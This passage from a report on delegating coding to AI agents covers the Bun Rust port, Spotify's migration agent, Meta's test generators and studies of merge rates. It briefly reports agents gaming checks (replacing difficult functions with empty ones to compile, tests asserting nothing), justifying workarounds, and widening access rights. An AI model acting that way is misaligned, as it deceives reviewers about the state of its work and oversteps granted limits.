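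Another mistake came from a placeholder left in the code. The port set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment that the real value would follow, while the original used up to 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. Evidently no test used that many files, and it would have been an unusual test to write. Old tests are perhaps hard to rely on in general because people write them for the mistakes they expect from the old code, and a translation introduces different ones.

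Nineteen regressions in a million new lines is still a small number, but it includes only those found by July 8, less than two months after the merge, when the Rust version was available only as a preview. The port had been heavily used by then, because Claude Code had been running on it since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code uses the port by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy, though this doesn't show that the port is correct.

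For most of the port's eleven days, Sumner read the outputs and changed the workflows when they went wrong, so the port was not a single delegated task. Early on, copies of Claude working in the same folder disrupted each other's uncommitted work, and he had to ban the commands responsible. Later, some copies met the goal of making the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. VirtusLab's rule, under which a second prompt disqualifies a pull request, would exclude the port as a whole, though many of the thousands of small tasks inside it ran without any steering. Sumner's policy was to correct the loop instead of the code it produced, which is probably the only way one person can supervise a million lines.

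### The same change in thousands of components

Most companies are more likely to need one modest change in many places than a rewrite of half a million lines in another language. The music service Spotify had a system for this, called Fleet Management, well before it used agents. Engineers write a script that edits code, and the system applies it to thousands of components and opens a pull request for each. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), this scripted system has produced around half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. The scripts are ordinary programs, although people sometimes quote such figures as though AI had done the work.

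Scripts work well until the code varies. Spotify's script for the seemingly simple job of updating Java libraries grew to more than 20,000 lines to handle all the exceptions. In February 2025 the company began replacing such scripts with an agent, known internally as Honk, that takes instructions in plain English. Spotify kept the rest of the system, including the parts that choose the repositories, open the pull requests and collect the reviews. By that November, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports a rate of 1,000 every ten days by the following March.

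Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) covers the environment an agent needs when nobody is directly supervising it. Spotify uses a loop much like the one for the rename. According to the company's webinar description, the system checks the code's style, compiles it and runs the tests, then feeds any errors back to the agent for a set number of rounds. A second model compares the result with the instruction and rejects changes that go beyond it. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, this second model stops about a quarter of the agent's sessions, and the agent then corrects the problem in half of those.

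The same summary lists three ways a session can fail. The agent may produce no pull request, one that fails the checks, or one that passes them but is wrong. The first two waste some time and computing. The third can become an escaped defect, and the judge is there partly because builds and tests don't show whether an agent has also "improved" something nobody mentioned. This is a useful extra check for a refactor, since a change outside the instruction is suspicious even when it does no harm. But a model that reads a change can miss things too, and the quarter it stops doesn't show how many bad changes it lets through.

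Spotify estimates that the agent saved 60 to 90 percent of the time on migrations over writing the code by hand. It does not explain how it measured this, or whether the figure includes review. Spotify later had to move about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data in stages) off some old datasets. ZenML's *Background Coding Agents for Large-Scale Dataset Migrations* (2026), a summary of the project, reports 240 automated pull requests. The agent did well where teams had built their pipelines in a standard way and had trouble where they had not. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* puts the estimated saving at a fairly modest ten engineering weeks.

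This matches the calculation in the previous section. Standardized code makes a usable result more likely and lets one instruction serve for hundreds of changes, so specifying each change takes almost no effort. A company whose teams each build things differently would have to write many instructions.

### What makes a generated test worth keeping

The existing tests provide the standard of correctness for a refactor, but a new test needs a standard from another source. If a new test fails, either the code has a fault or the test expects the wrong result, and usually nothing in the repository shows which. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

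Meta's first large system, from 2023, avoided the problem by discarding every test that failed. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system extended the tests that engineers had already written for Instagram and Facebook. Each new test had to build, pass five times in a row, and raise coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. The repeated runs filter out flaky tests, which pass or fail at random.

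In a trial on 86 test classes (files that group related tests), the system produced at least one test that built for 75 percent of the classes, one that also passed reliably for 57 percent, and one that also added coverage for 25 percent. Only about one in 25 individual attempts succeeded. This hardly matters if a machine discards the failures, because they use computing time but nobody's attention. Engineers reviewed the remaining tests. At Meta's first trial event, they rejected one that had passed all three filters but ran a new function without checking anything. The model had left a note in it saying that somebody should add the check later.

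The model in that case at least left a note. A test can be just as empty and look finished, as in this example from the online shop:

```python
def total_with_tax(prices, rate):
    return sum(prices) * (1 + rate)
def test_total_with_tax():
    total = total_with_tax([10, 30], 0.25)
    assert total is not None
```

The test builds and always passes. If no other test used the function, it also raises the function's coverage from 0 to 100 percent. Its last line checks only that the function returns something, but that is enough to satisfy a rule that every test must check something. If a later edit changed the plus sign to a minus, the shop would charge 30 for this order instead of 50, and the test would still pass.

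Replacing the last line with `assert total == 50` makes it a real test, although the coverage stays the same. Even a test with an exact comparison can miss an error if its input is badly chosen. For example, a test that expects an empty order to cost 0 passes with either the plus or the minus. Coverage measures only which lines the tests have run, not whether the tests would catch an error in them.

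### Planting a fault first

Mutation testing deals with this directly. A tool copies the code and adds a deliberate fault, such as the minus sign above. The faulty copy is called a mutant. At least one test should fail on it, and if they all pass, the tests can't detect that fault. The technique is decades old, but traditional tools apply mechanical rules that produce enormous numbers of mutants, most of them uninteresting.

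Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used a language model to plant fewer and more relevant faults. They were interested in privacy, and started from a description of a privacy fault that had occurred in earlier development. The loop then ran as follows:

1. A model rewrites a class (a unit of code) so that it contains a similar fault.
2. The system builds the faulty version and runs the existing tests. If one of them fails, the team is already protected against this fault, and the system drops it.
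3. A second prompt asks whether the faulty version really behaves differently from the original. Many don't, and no test could ever tell them apart.
4. The model writes a test that should pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version.
5. The system runs the test on both, and keeps it only if it does exactly that.
6. An engineer reviews the test, with the planted fault as an example of what it catches.

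In the last two months of 2024, Meta applied this to 10,795 classes in seven groups of products, including WhatsApp and Instagram. The system kept 4,660 faults that it classified as real and undetected, and generated 571 tests. The previous year's filter would have discarded nearly half of these tests, because 277 added no line coverage, although each catches a fault that no existing test had caught. The older system, built to increase coverage, wrote tests for far more classes but caught only 2.4 percent of the planted faults, compared with 15 percent for the new one.

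Fifteen percent leaves most of the known gaps open. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports much better results on short programming exercises, where its tests caught 89.5 percent of the planted faults in one set and 89.1 percent in another. These results aren't really comparable with Meta's, because Meta counted only faults that its existing tests had missed, and its classes depend on a lot of surrounding code. A team with an old, tangled system will probably get a result closer to Meta's.

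Engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36 percent relevant to privacy. They liked many of the others for covering an awkward special case or previously untested code. Planting a fault guarantees that a test can detect that fault, but people still have to judge whether the fault was worth guarding against.

Both systems share a deeper limit. They keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they treat that code as correct. Suppose the shop's function already had the minus sign by mistake. A model reading the code might write a test that expects 30. That test would build, pass and add coverage. The mutation method would also keep it if the planted fault changed the minus to a plus, because the test would fail on the changed code, even though that code is correct. The team would then have a test that fails when a developer fixes the bug.

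The tests are therefore good at preserving behaviour, as a refactor requires, but poor at finding existing mistakes. If an agent writes the missing tests for legacy code, someone who knows the business should check the expected values before a refactor relies on them, at least where money or personal data is involved.

### Tests that should fail

A third Meta system, in production since September 2025, keeps the kind of test that the earlier two discarded. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the old code and fail on a newly proposed change. These tests can't join the test suite because they fail, but they are meant to reveal a difference in behaviour before the change goes in.

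The better of the system's two methods starts by inferring what the change is for. A model reads the code, title and summary, and lists mistakes someone might make in attempting the change. It plants each mistake in the old version, writes tests that detect it, and runs those tests on the real change. This method produced a failing test for 7.9 percent of changes, compared with 4 percent for the simpler method, which treats the change itself as the planted fault.

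Most failures don't indicate a bug, because code changes are usually meant to change behaviour. Meta therefore uses further rules and models to judge which failures look like real faults, and this cut the amount people had to review by about 70 percent. From mid-September to the end of October, the team sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether a difference was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other engineers each spent a few minutes on a message that didn't uncover a bug. One useful message in five seems worth that time, but the system checked only changes that Meta had already rated high-risk, so a team that ran it on every change should expect a lower proportion.

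The method should suit refactors especially well, although Becker and colleagues don't report results for them separately. A refactor isn't meant to change the code's behavior, so the team doesn't have to work out whether the author intended a difference, which otherwise takes most of the effort. Some false alarms would remain, for instance when a test relies on a function's old name. The team could still let a failing test block the change automatically, which would be intolerable for new features.

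### Documentation

The loop for documentation starts like the one for a refactor. When `calc_total` is renamed `total_with_tax`, an agent can search the manual, comments and tutorials for the old name, rewrite the passages, rebuild the pages and open a pull request. The loops differ at the checking step, because a machine can test only some of the pages' content.

Examples are the easiest part of documentation to check. Python includes a tool, doctest, that runs the examples and compares their output with the output printed on the page. If the manual shows that `total_with_tax([10, 30], 0.25)` gives 50.0 and a later change makes it 30.0, the check fails and the agent has an error to work on. Link checkers are just as simple, since they request each address and report those that don't respond. The table shows how little of a single page of the shop's manual these checks cover.

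| Content of the page | What a machine can check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An example with its output | That running it gives this output | The example may leave out the case that readers need |
| A link to the page on tax settings | That the page exists | It may describe last year's settings |
| "Takes a list of prices and a rate" | That the function has two inputs with these names | A reader may enter 25 where the function expects 0.25 |
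| "Delivery charges are not taxed" | Nothing directly, though someone could write a test for it | The sentence may have been true only until March |
| "We round at the end because the tax office requires it" | Nothing | The agent may have made the reason up |

As the fourth row shows, a statement about what the code does can often be turned into a test, which makes more of the documentation checkable and as reliable as the test. The reasons in the fifth row can't be tested this way, because the code shows what it does but not why anyone wanted it that way. Developers read documentation largely to learn these reasons, and a language model can supply a plausible one whether or not it is true.

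Code can build and pass its tests even when a comment in it is false, as a side result from Foster and colleagues shows. They examined 381 of the planted faults by hand and found that in 93 of them the model had only added a comment describing a fault that did not exist. One such comment said that the program fails to check whether a user is inactive. Every one of those files built and passed its tests. The model was under instructions to create faults, so this result doesn't show how often agents write false comments in normal work, but the same checks would let a false comment through in any setting.

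The comments also misled the next model, which was prompted to look for harmless changes and tended to take a bug described in a comment for a real one. When the researchers removed the added comments first, the system failed to recognise 8 harmless changes, down from 72. This gives some experimental support to the worry, prompted by Atlassian's research, that an error in documentation may mislead the next agent. Sumner had a related problem with Bun when Claude began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification.

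Some documents can't be checked against code. At Spotify, engineers use the background agent to turn discussions in Slack, the company's chat tool, into architecture decision records, which are short notes on what a team decided about its software and why. The agent can check that a note has the usual headings, but only the people in the discussion can say whether it gives their reasons correctly. Spotify says this use is popular but publishes no count of the notes and no error rate, so their accuracy is unknown.

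Instructions are a more promising case because a machine can follow them. If the manual explains how to restore the shop's database from a backup, a loop can carry out the steps on a spare machine and check whether the orders come back. A plain script is better for this than an agent because it runs only the commands in the manual and stops where they are wrong. An agent may work out a missing step and carry on, so the check would pass on instructions that would leave an employee stuck.

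## How often is agents' work accepted, task type by task type?

Google, Meta and Spotify reported on their own systems, but in public repositories anyone can check which pull requests came from an agent and whether the project merged them. Most research of this kind uses AIDev, a dataset collected from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The agents' shares are very uneven. Codex made 90 percent of the pull requests in the dataset's first version, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced.

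*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists the signs used to identify agents' work in the AIDev dataset: a bot account, a label that the agent's platform adds, or a note in the commit data. These signs don't show how closely a developer steered the agent, so the dataset mixes delegated tasks with assisted work.

To study task types, researchers use a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that each have more than 100 GitHub stars. A language model sorted these pull requests by task type. They date from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025, so they show what agents could do more than a year ago, and acceptance rates may have changed a good deal since.

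### Acceptance by task type

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this set to 7,156 closed pull requests, all from repositories with one of two permissive licences and all with a review or comment from somebody other than the creator. Of these, 69.3 percent were merged. Chores (routine upkeep, such as raising a version number) had the highest merge rate, at 84.0 percent, and attempts to make code faster had the lowest, at 55.4 percent. Tests, which developers often name as a safe first choice for delegation, were merged only 61.5 percent of the time, less often than new features.

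Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, used nearly the whole set and calculated the share of each agent's submitted pull requests that were merged. The third column of the table averages these rates, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, so its figures are approximate.

| Task type | Pinna and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues, five agents combined | Codex alone | Copilot alone |
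|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | 84.0% | 69% | 84% | 44% |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 84% | 92% | 61% |
| Refactors | 71.2% | 70% | 80% | 48% |
| Features | 66.1% | 71% | 81% | 38% |
| Fixes | 66.0% | 65% | 82% | 42% |
| Tests | 61.5% | 79% | 84% | 37% |
| Performance | 55.4% | 55% | 68% | 27% |

Tests rise from second-last to second place mostly because Codex opened 2,029 of the 2,356 test pull requests, and projects merged its work of every type more often than Copilot's or Devin's. Projects merged each agent's tests and features at similar rates: 84 and 81 percent for Codex, 62 and 60 for Cursor, 50 and 54 for Devin, and 37 and 38 for Copilot. If each agent's share of the tests and of the features had matched its share of all pull requests, about 71 percent of tests and 69 percent of features would have been merged.

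The requirement of an outside comment also matters. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6 percent of the pull requests overall and 98.2 percent of Codex's. Pinna and colleagues' filters reduced Codex's share of the sample from 65 to 28 percent. Projects merged 84 percent of all Codex's test pull requests but only 59.6 percent of those that passed the filters, while its merge rate for fixes hardly changed. Perhaps people comment on a test mainly when something is wrong with it.

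The two studies also differ in how they treat open pull requests. Pinna and colleagues left them out, whereas Rahman and colleagues' method counts them as not merged. Counting them this way lowers the acceptance rates of agents whose work tends to wait for a reviewer.

Neither set of figures shows how likely a careful reviewer is to accept an agent's test. Many of the pull requests in the larger set may have had no careful reviewer, and the smaller set probably overrepresents those that ran into trouble. The data, including the 61.5 percent figure, therefore don't show whether tests are riskier or safer to delegate than features.

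The top and bottom of the list are more reliable. Documentation was accepted more often than features for all five agents, by 11 to 23 percentage points. Performance work was accepted less often than features, by 11 to 19 points, for every agent except Claude Code, which had submitted only three performance pull requests. Projects merged 83.0 percent of Codex's fixes and 45.6 percent of Devin's, a wider gap than the one between chores and performance work. Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in acceptance, but that seems too strong, at least for fixes.

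### How easier tasks can make an agent look better

Suppose the online shop tries two agents for three months and counts how many of their pull requests it merges.

| | Documentation | Features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Agent B did better at both kinds of work, yet agent A is ten points ahead overall because four-fifths of its tasks were documentation, which the shop accepts more often. A manager who looked only at the last column would keep the wrong agent. The manager can correct for this by applying each agent's two rates to the same mix of tasks. With equal numbers of each kind of task, agent A's overall rate would be 72.5 percent and agent B's 77.5 percent.

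One agent's overall acceptance rate can also change over time because its mix of tasks changes. If the shop gives agent B more documentation tasks next quarter, agent B's overall rate will rise even if the agent hasn't improved. Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.8 points a week over 32 weeks, even though features, which projects accept less often, made up a growing share of its work. Pinna and colleagues therefore suspect that the rise understates Devin's real improvement.

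Even within one task type, agents' acceptance rates aren't directly comparable if the agents work for different teams. Agent B's features may have gone to a strict payments team, and agent A's to a team that merges nearly everything.

### How much depends on the repository

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed. About two-fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after he accounted for the size and type of the change, the agent, and visible features of the repository such as popularity. He also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same 280 repositories, and the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents. He found the same pattern for rejections.

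A merge rate pooled across repositories can therefore mislead. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests don't account for this clustering, so some of the differences they report between agents may be less certain than they look.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) does account for differences between repositories, and it uses somewhat newer data. It covers 9,428 pull requests by agents from 489 Python repositories, collected up to November 20, 2025. The raw merge rates were 90 percent for Codex and 76 percent for Claude Code. After adjustment for the repository, the estimates were 73.5 percent for Codex and 84.3 percent for Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's higher raw rate probably came from repositories that merged its work in large numbers.

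Acceptance also tends to be higher where teams have more experience with an agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code. The acceptance rate was 37 percent in repositories where the agent was new and 70 percent in those that had already merged 20 or more of its pull requests. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst task types in Pinna and colleagues' figures. The rate may rise because teams learn which tasks to give an agent, or because they review its work less closely. A team deciding what to delegate will probably learn more from its own record with an agent than from a published average.

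### Repairs and abandoned requests

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without it. Projects merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests (83.8 percent) and 91.0 percent of the others. The accepted work often needed repairs before it was merged.

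Among the 475 pull requests, 214 received further commits before the merge. The researchers read these commits and sorted them by purpose, sometimes assigning several purposes to one pull request.

| Purpose of the revision | Share of the 214 revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Refactoring | 27.1% |
| Code style | 23.4% |
| Chores | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |

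So at least one in five of the accepted pull requests had a bug that somebody noticed in time. In one, when a file operation failed, the code gave a warning and carried on, although it should have stopped before it could damage anything.

Of the human pull requests that projects merged, 41.5 percent also received further commits, and the difference from the agent's 45.1 percent could be due to chance, so the revisions don't show that the agent's work was unusually poor. Claude co-authored revisions in 88 of its 214 revised pull requests, so people didn't do all the repairs by hand. Projects accepted 84 percent of Claude Code's pull requests, but merged only 46 percent exactly as first submitted. For a team calculating whether delegation is worthwhile, the chance of a usable result lies between these two figures, depending on how much repair the team is prepared to do.

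A rejection is even harder to interpret. Watanabe and colleagues examined 92 pull requests that projects had turned down and found no explanation for 59. Among the rest, the most common reason was that somebody had solved the problem another way. Developers had opened five only to trigger the automatic checks, with no intention of merging them, and only four were rejected for technical faults.

Other research supports this. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which the most common causes of rejection were reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicate pull requests, and failing builds or tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7 percent of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46.41 percent rejection rate for agents' bug fixes, but adds that most of the reasons were unrelated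 to whether anyone had verified the fix.

Projects merge 66 percent of agents' fixes, but some of the other 34 percent were good changes that nobody read. Good changes may go unmerged more often in some task types than in others. For example, two people are more likely to fix the same urgent bug at once than to write the same page of documentation.

### Newer evidence from infrastructure code

The newest large study to break acceptance down by type of change covers infrastructure as code, the files that describe the servers, networks and access rights a system needs. A tool sets these up from the files, so a mistake in one file can open a private database to the internet or delete it.

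Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026. They searched every commit for traces of agents and found many that weren't named in the pull request. These "silent" agents, whose work usually appears under a developer's name, outnumbered declared ones by 2.6 to 1. AIDev mainly captures declared agents, so it probably misses much of agents' work.

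Projects merged 87.4 percent of the silent agents' pull requests and 78.9 percent of people's. Within the same repositories, however, the silent agents' merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than people's. As in the example of the two agents, the difference lies in where the agents were used, this time by repository instead of task type. Developers used silent agents mostly in repositories with high merge rates, which also merged 86.2 percent of people's pull requests.

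Who submits the work also seems to matter. Copilot's pull requests had a merge rate of 86.6 percent when a developer submitted them and 70.3 percent when Copilot opened them itself. Developers may have chosen the better ones or corrected mistakes before submitting, or reviewers may trust a colleague more than a bot.

Barrak and colleagues then sorted the types of change into three groups, using several signs of risk and the silent agents' acceptance rates within repositories.

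| Group | Types of change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Changing settings, fixing errors, formatting | Accepted about as often as people's work, with few signs of risk |
| Delegate with targeted review | Creating, extending, migrating, refactoring or removing infrastructure | No clear shortfall in acceptance, but more signs of risk |
| Further evidence needed | Upgrades, documentation, tests | Accepted less often than people's work |

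The middle group is the most useful because the researchers name the danger to look for. Among the agents' extensions of existing infrastructure, 24.1 percent gave a person or program wider access rights. About a quarter of their migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data. A reviewer who knows this can focus on the access rights or the database instead of reading every line with equal care. Most of these changes would have been in the first group if they had been sorted by their high acceptance rate alone.

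The results for the last group are less reliable than they look, and agents may be good at all three types of task in it. A language model had assigned the types, and the researchers checked 20 rejected pull requests of each type by hand. Only 7 of the 20 documentation pull requests and 7 of the 20 test pull requests had the right label. Many of the others were features that came with a test or a page of documentation. Nearly all the upgrades were labeled correctly, but software had closed several of them as out of date, or a newer upgrade had replaced them.

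Barrak and colleagues call the grouping exploratory. They chose its thresholds after seeing the results, and it doesn't apply to openly declared agents; projects merged those agents' work less often for nearly every type of change. It would be rash for a company to copy the grouping, though it could use the same method.

The labelling mistakes also cast some doubt on the AIDev figures, because AIDev too used a language model to give each pull request a single type. When Watanabe and colleagues sorted 213 of Claude Code's merged pull requests by hand, 39.9 percent had more than one purpose, most often a feature with tests. The table counts a pull request like that in only one of the two rows. The error rate for AIDev may be different from the one for infrastructure code, but small differences between neighbouring rows are weak evidence.

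### What does a merge prove?

A merge shows at least that a person or an automatic rule accepted the change, but there is often little time for review after the pull request opens. Russo found that 57.7 percent of the agents' merged pull requests in AIDev's smaller set were merged within six minutes of opening. Only 39.7 percent of all the pull requests, merged or not, drew a review or comment from another account, and that account could be a bot. A merge after two minutes is therefore little evidence that a second person examined the change, though the developer who started the agent may have read it carefully before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace.

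This doubt applies most to documentation. Pinna and colleagues suggest that its high acceptance rate may partly reflect laxer review, and automatic checks would seldom catch a false explanation that a reviewer let through. The 82 percent acceptance rate is therefore better evidence that projects will accept agents' documentation than that the documentation is correct.

Careful reviewers can hold code to a much higher standard than passing the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to judge 296 changes written by AI. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from public Python projects and uses automated tests to decide whether each is solved. All the changes in the main comparison had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know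 whether a person or a model had written each change.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR treated 68 percent as the most a model could be expected to reach. A model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent on this scale. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes only broke style rules, but others damaged code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the problem.

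The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to criticism as a developer would, though it also favors them because the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later models may well do better, but the result still matters for any loop that stops when the tests pass.

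The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. If experienced people disagree this much about finished human work, a five-point gap between tests and features means very little.

Reviewers also differ in how far they look beyond the change itself. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, some from as late as September 2026, and found that 6.5 percent named existing code that the change didn't touch. His method misses many such references, and people's pull requests showed a similar pattern. Still, this kind of comment would have saved the shop's accounting job, and merge rates don't show whether anyone made one.

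A more direct test is whether merged code later proves faulty. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people to see which had introduced bugs. The agents' work was no worse, and in places slightly better, though most of the differences could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but the data end in November 2025, so bugs that came to light later are not counted. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study, which found that developers changed agents' code less often than people's, but that the changes they did make to agents' code were more often corrections.

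Tracing bugs in this way works better for features and fixes than for tests, because a test that checks nothing causes no bug of its own. If it lets someone else's mistake through months later, the trace will lead to the change that contained the mistake, and the empty test will still count as accepted work.

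## Which decisions do people keep?

Somebody has to decide whether a change is worth making, whether to merge it, and whether customers should then get it. The table lists the decisions about a change in order, with the shop's rename as the example, and gives the usual arrangement in 2026.

| Decision | For the rename | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Is a misleading name worth fixing now? | A person |
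| How to design it | What should the new name be, and should the old one keep working for a while? | Mostly a person, though the agent settles some points |
| What counts as done | Which tests must pass, and must the manual change too? | Mostly a person, though the agent fills gaps in the instruction |
| What the agent may touch | May it edit the shipping module or the settings files? | A person in advance, with software to enforce the limits |
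| Whether to merge | Is this pull request good enough? | Usually a person, or a rule for low-risk changes |
| Whether to release | Do customers get the new version tonight? | A person, or a release rule that people wrote |
| Whether to roll back | Does the failed accounting job justify restoring the old version? | A person, or an alarm with a fixed threshold |

The evidence is much better for the decisions at the top of the table than for those at the bottom, because people discuss the early decisions with the agent, which leaves a transcript. The last two rows are based mostly on common practice.

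### What to build, how to design it and what counts as done

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In every session, a person prompted Claude, Claude worked for a while, and the person prompted it again. A little over half the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. In the rest, people ran software, planned changes, explored existing systems, analysed data or wrote documents.

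On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counted as done. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use or which commands to run. A model listed every meaningful decision in each transcript and attributed each one to the person or to Claude.

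In the assisted rename, the developer would get credit for choosing the new name and leaving the shipping module alone, and Claude would get credit for most of the forty edits. This division makes sense because the developer knows things that aren't in the code. An agent can find every caller by searching the code, but it can't learn there that programmers keep adding the tax twice or that the shop has more urgent work this week. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) describes much the same division, in which AI handles the implementation while developers concentrate on design, review and decisions.

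The percentages give every decision equal weight, so naming a temporary variable could count as much as abandoning a database. The boundary between planning and execution is also debatable. Anthropic treats the choice of programming language as execution, but that choice was the most important decision when Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust. Planning combines the first three rows of the table, so the 70 percent figure doesn't show whether people keep decisions about the goal more often than decisions about the definition of done.

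A larger gap is that Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which it says make up a substantial share of activity. Those sessions probably include most fully delegated tasks. In such tasks, a developer may have made nearly all the planning decisions in one thorough instruction or left most of them to the agent with a single vague sentence, and the study can't show which is more common.

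In the sessions covered, Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when the person made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions.

People who knew the subject also got more work out of each prompt. Claude took about five actions per prompt for users it rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts, a difference of 140 percent. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work itself. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale added 9 percent to the number of actions, which compounds to about 41 percent over four steps.

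Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28 to 33 percent. The comparison is slightly circular, because the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly can make a competent person look like a novice. Having a software job mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success rate of 34 percent and everyone else 29 percent. An accountant who knows the tax rules might therefore be better at planning the change to the shop's tax function than a programmer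 who doesn't.

One person can also now decide more easily what to build without asking anyone. In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the code review company CodeRabbit, says that product managers used to filter ideas because engineers' time was expensive, and that this "gate is gone". Gill sells software for reviewing the code later, so he has a reason to stress the importance of that review. Still, if a request takes five minutes to specify, few people will hold a meeting about it first.

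### What the agent may touch

Claude makes a large share of execution decisions, including which files to edit and which commands to run, so somebody has to set limits. A developer can approve each action, but when one prompt sets off a hundred actions, she will either spend the afternoon approving them or stop reading the requests. It is more practical for the team to set general limits once on which folders, commands and accounts the agent can use, and have ordinary software enforce them every time.

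Teams often discover the right limits by accident. Sumner banned certain commands only after copies of Claude had disrupted each other's work. A team can set limits more deliberately by starting with the parts of the system where a mistake would do the most damage. Gill lists payment logic, authorization rules (who may do what), database structures and migrations, and the formats in which separate programs exchange data. He wants changes to any of these to go to an engineer who owns that part of the system, whether a person or an agent wrote them. A team could use the same list to decide which files an agent may not edit without permission.

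Changes to access rights need particular care because they can alter what an agent or program is allowed to do next. Barrak and colleagues found that agents often widen access when they extend infrastructure. An agent that can approve such changes itself can remove limits on access whenever a task seems to require it.

### Whether to merge

In November 2026, LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, released a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe, 325 completed it. The table shows some of the answers Kerner reported.

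| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before the merge | 82% |
| They understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| Their organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| They are very confident that they understand AI's changes as thoroughly as people's | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's architectural impact and blast radius | 18% |
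| Their organisation has clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applies them consistently | 14% |

The 82 percent alone may overstate how firmly people have kept the decision to merge. Of the respondents, 58 percent understand only the intent of the code, and another 11 percent mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40 percent work where people review nearly everything but understand only the code's intent themselves. Including the 11 percent raises that minimum to 51 percent.

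Partial understanding isn't always a problem. A reviewer who has read thirty of forty renamed files can safely skim the last ten, provided she knows they are all alike. But she does need to know where a change could do harm, and reviewers seem to lack this knowledge. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Written standards would help, but 42 percent said their organisations apply guidelines inconsistently, and another 42 percent said each team decides for itself.

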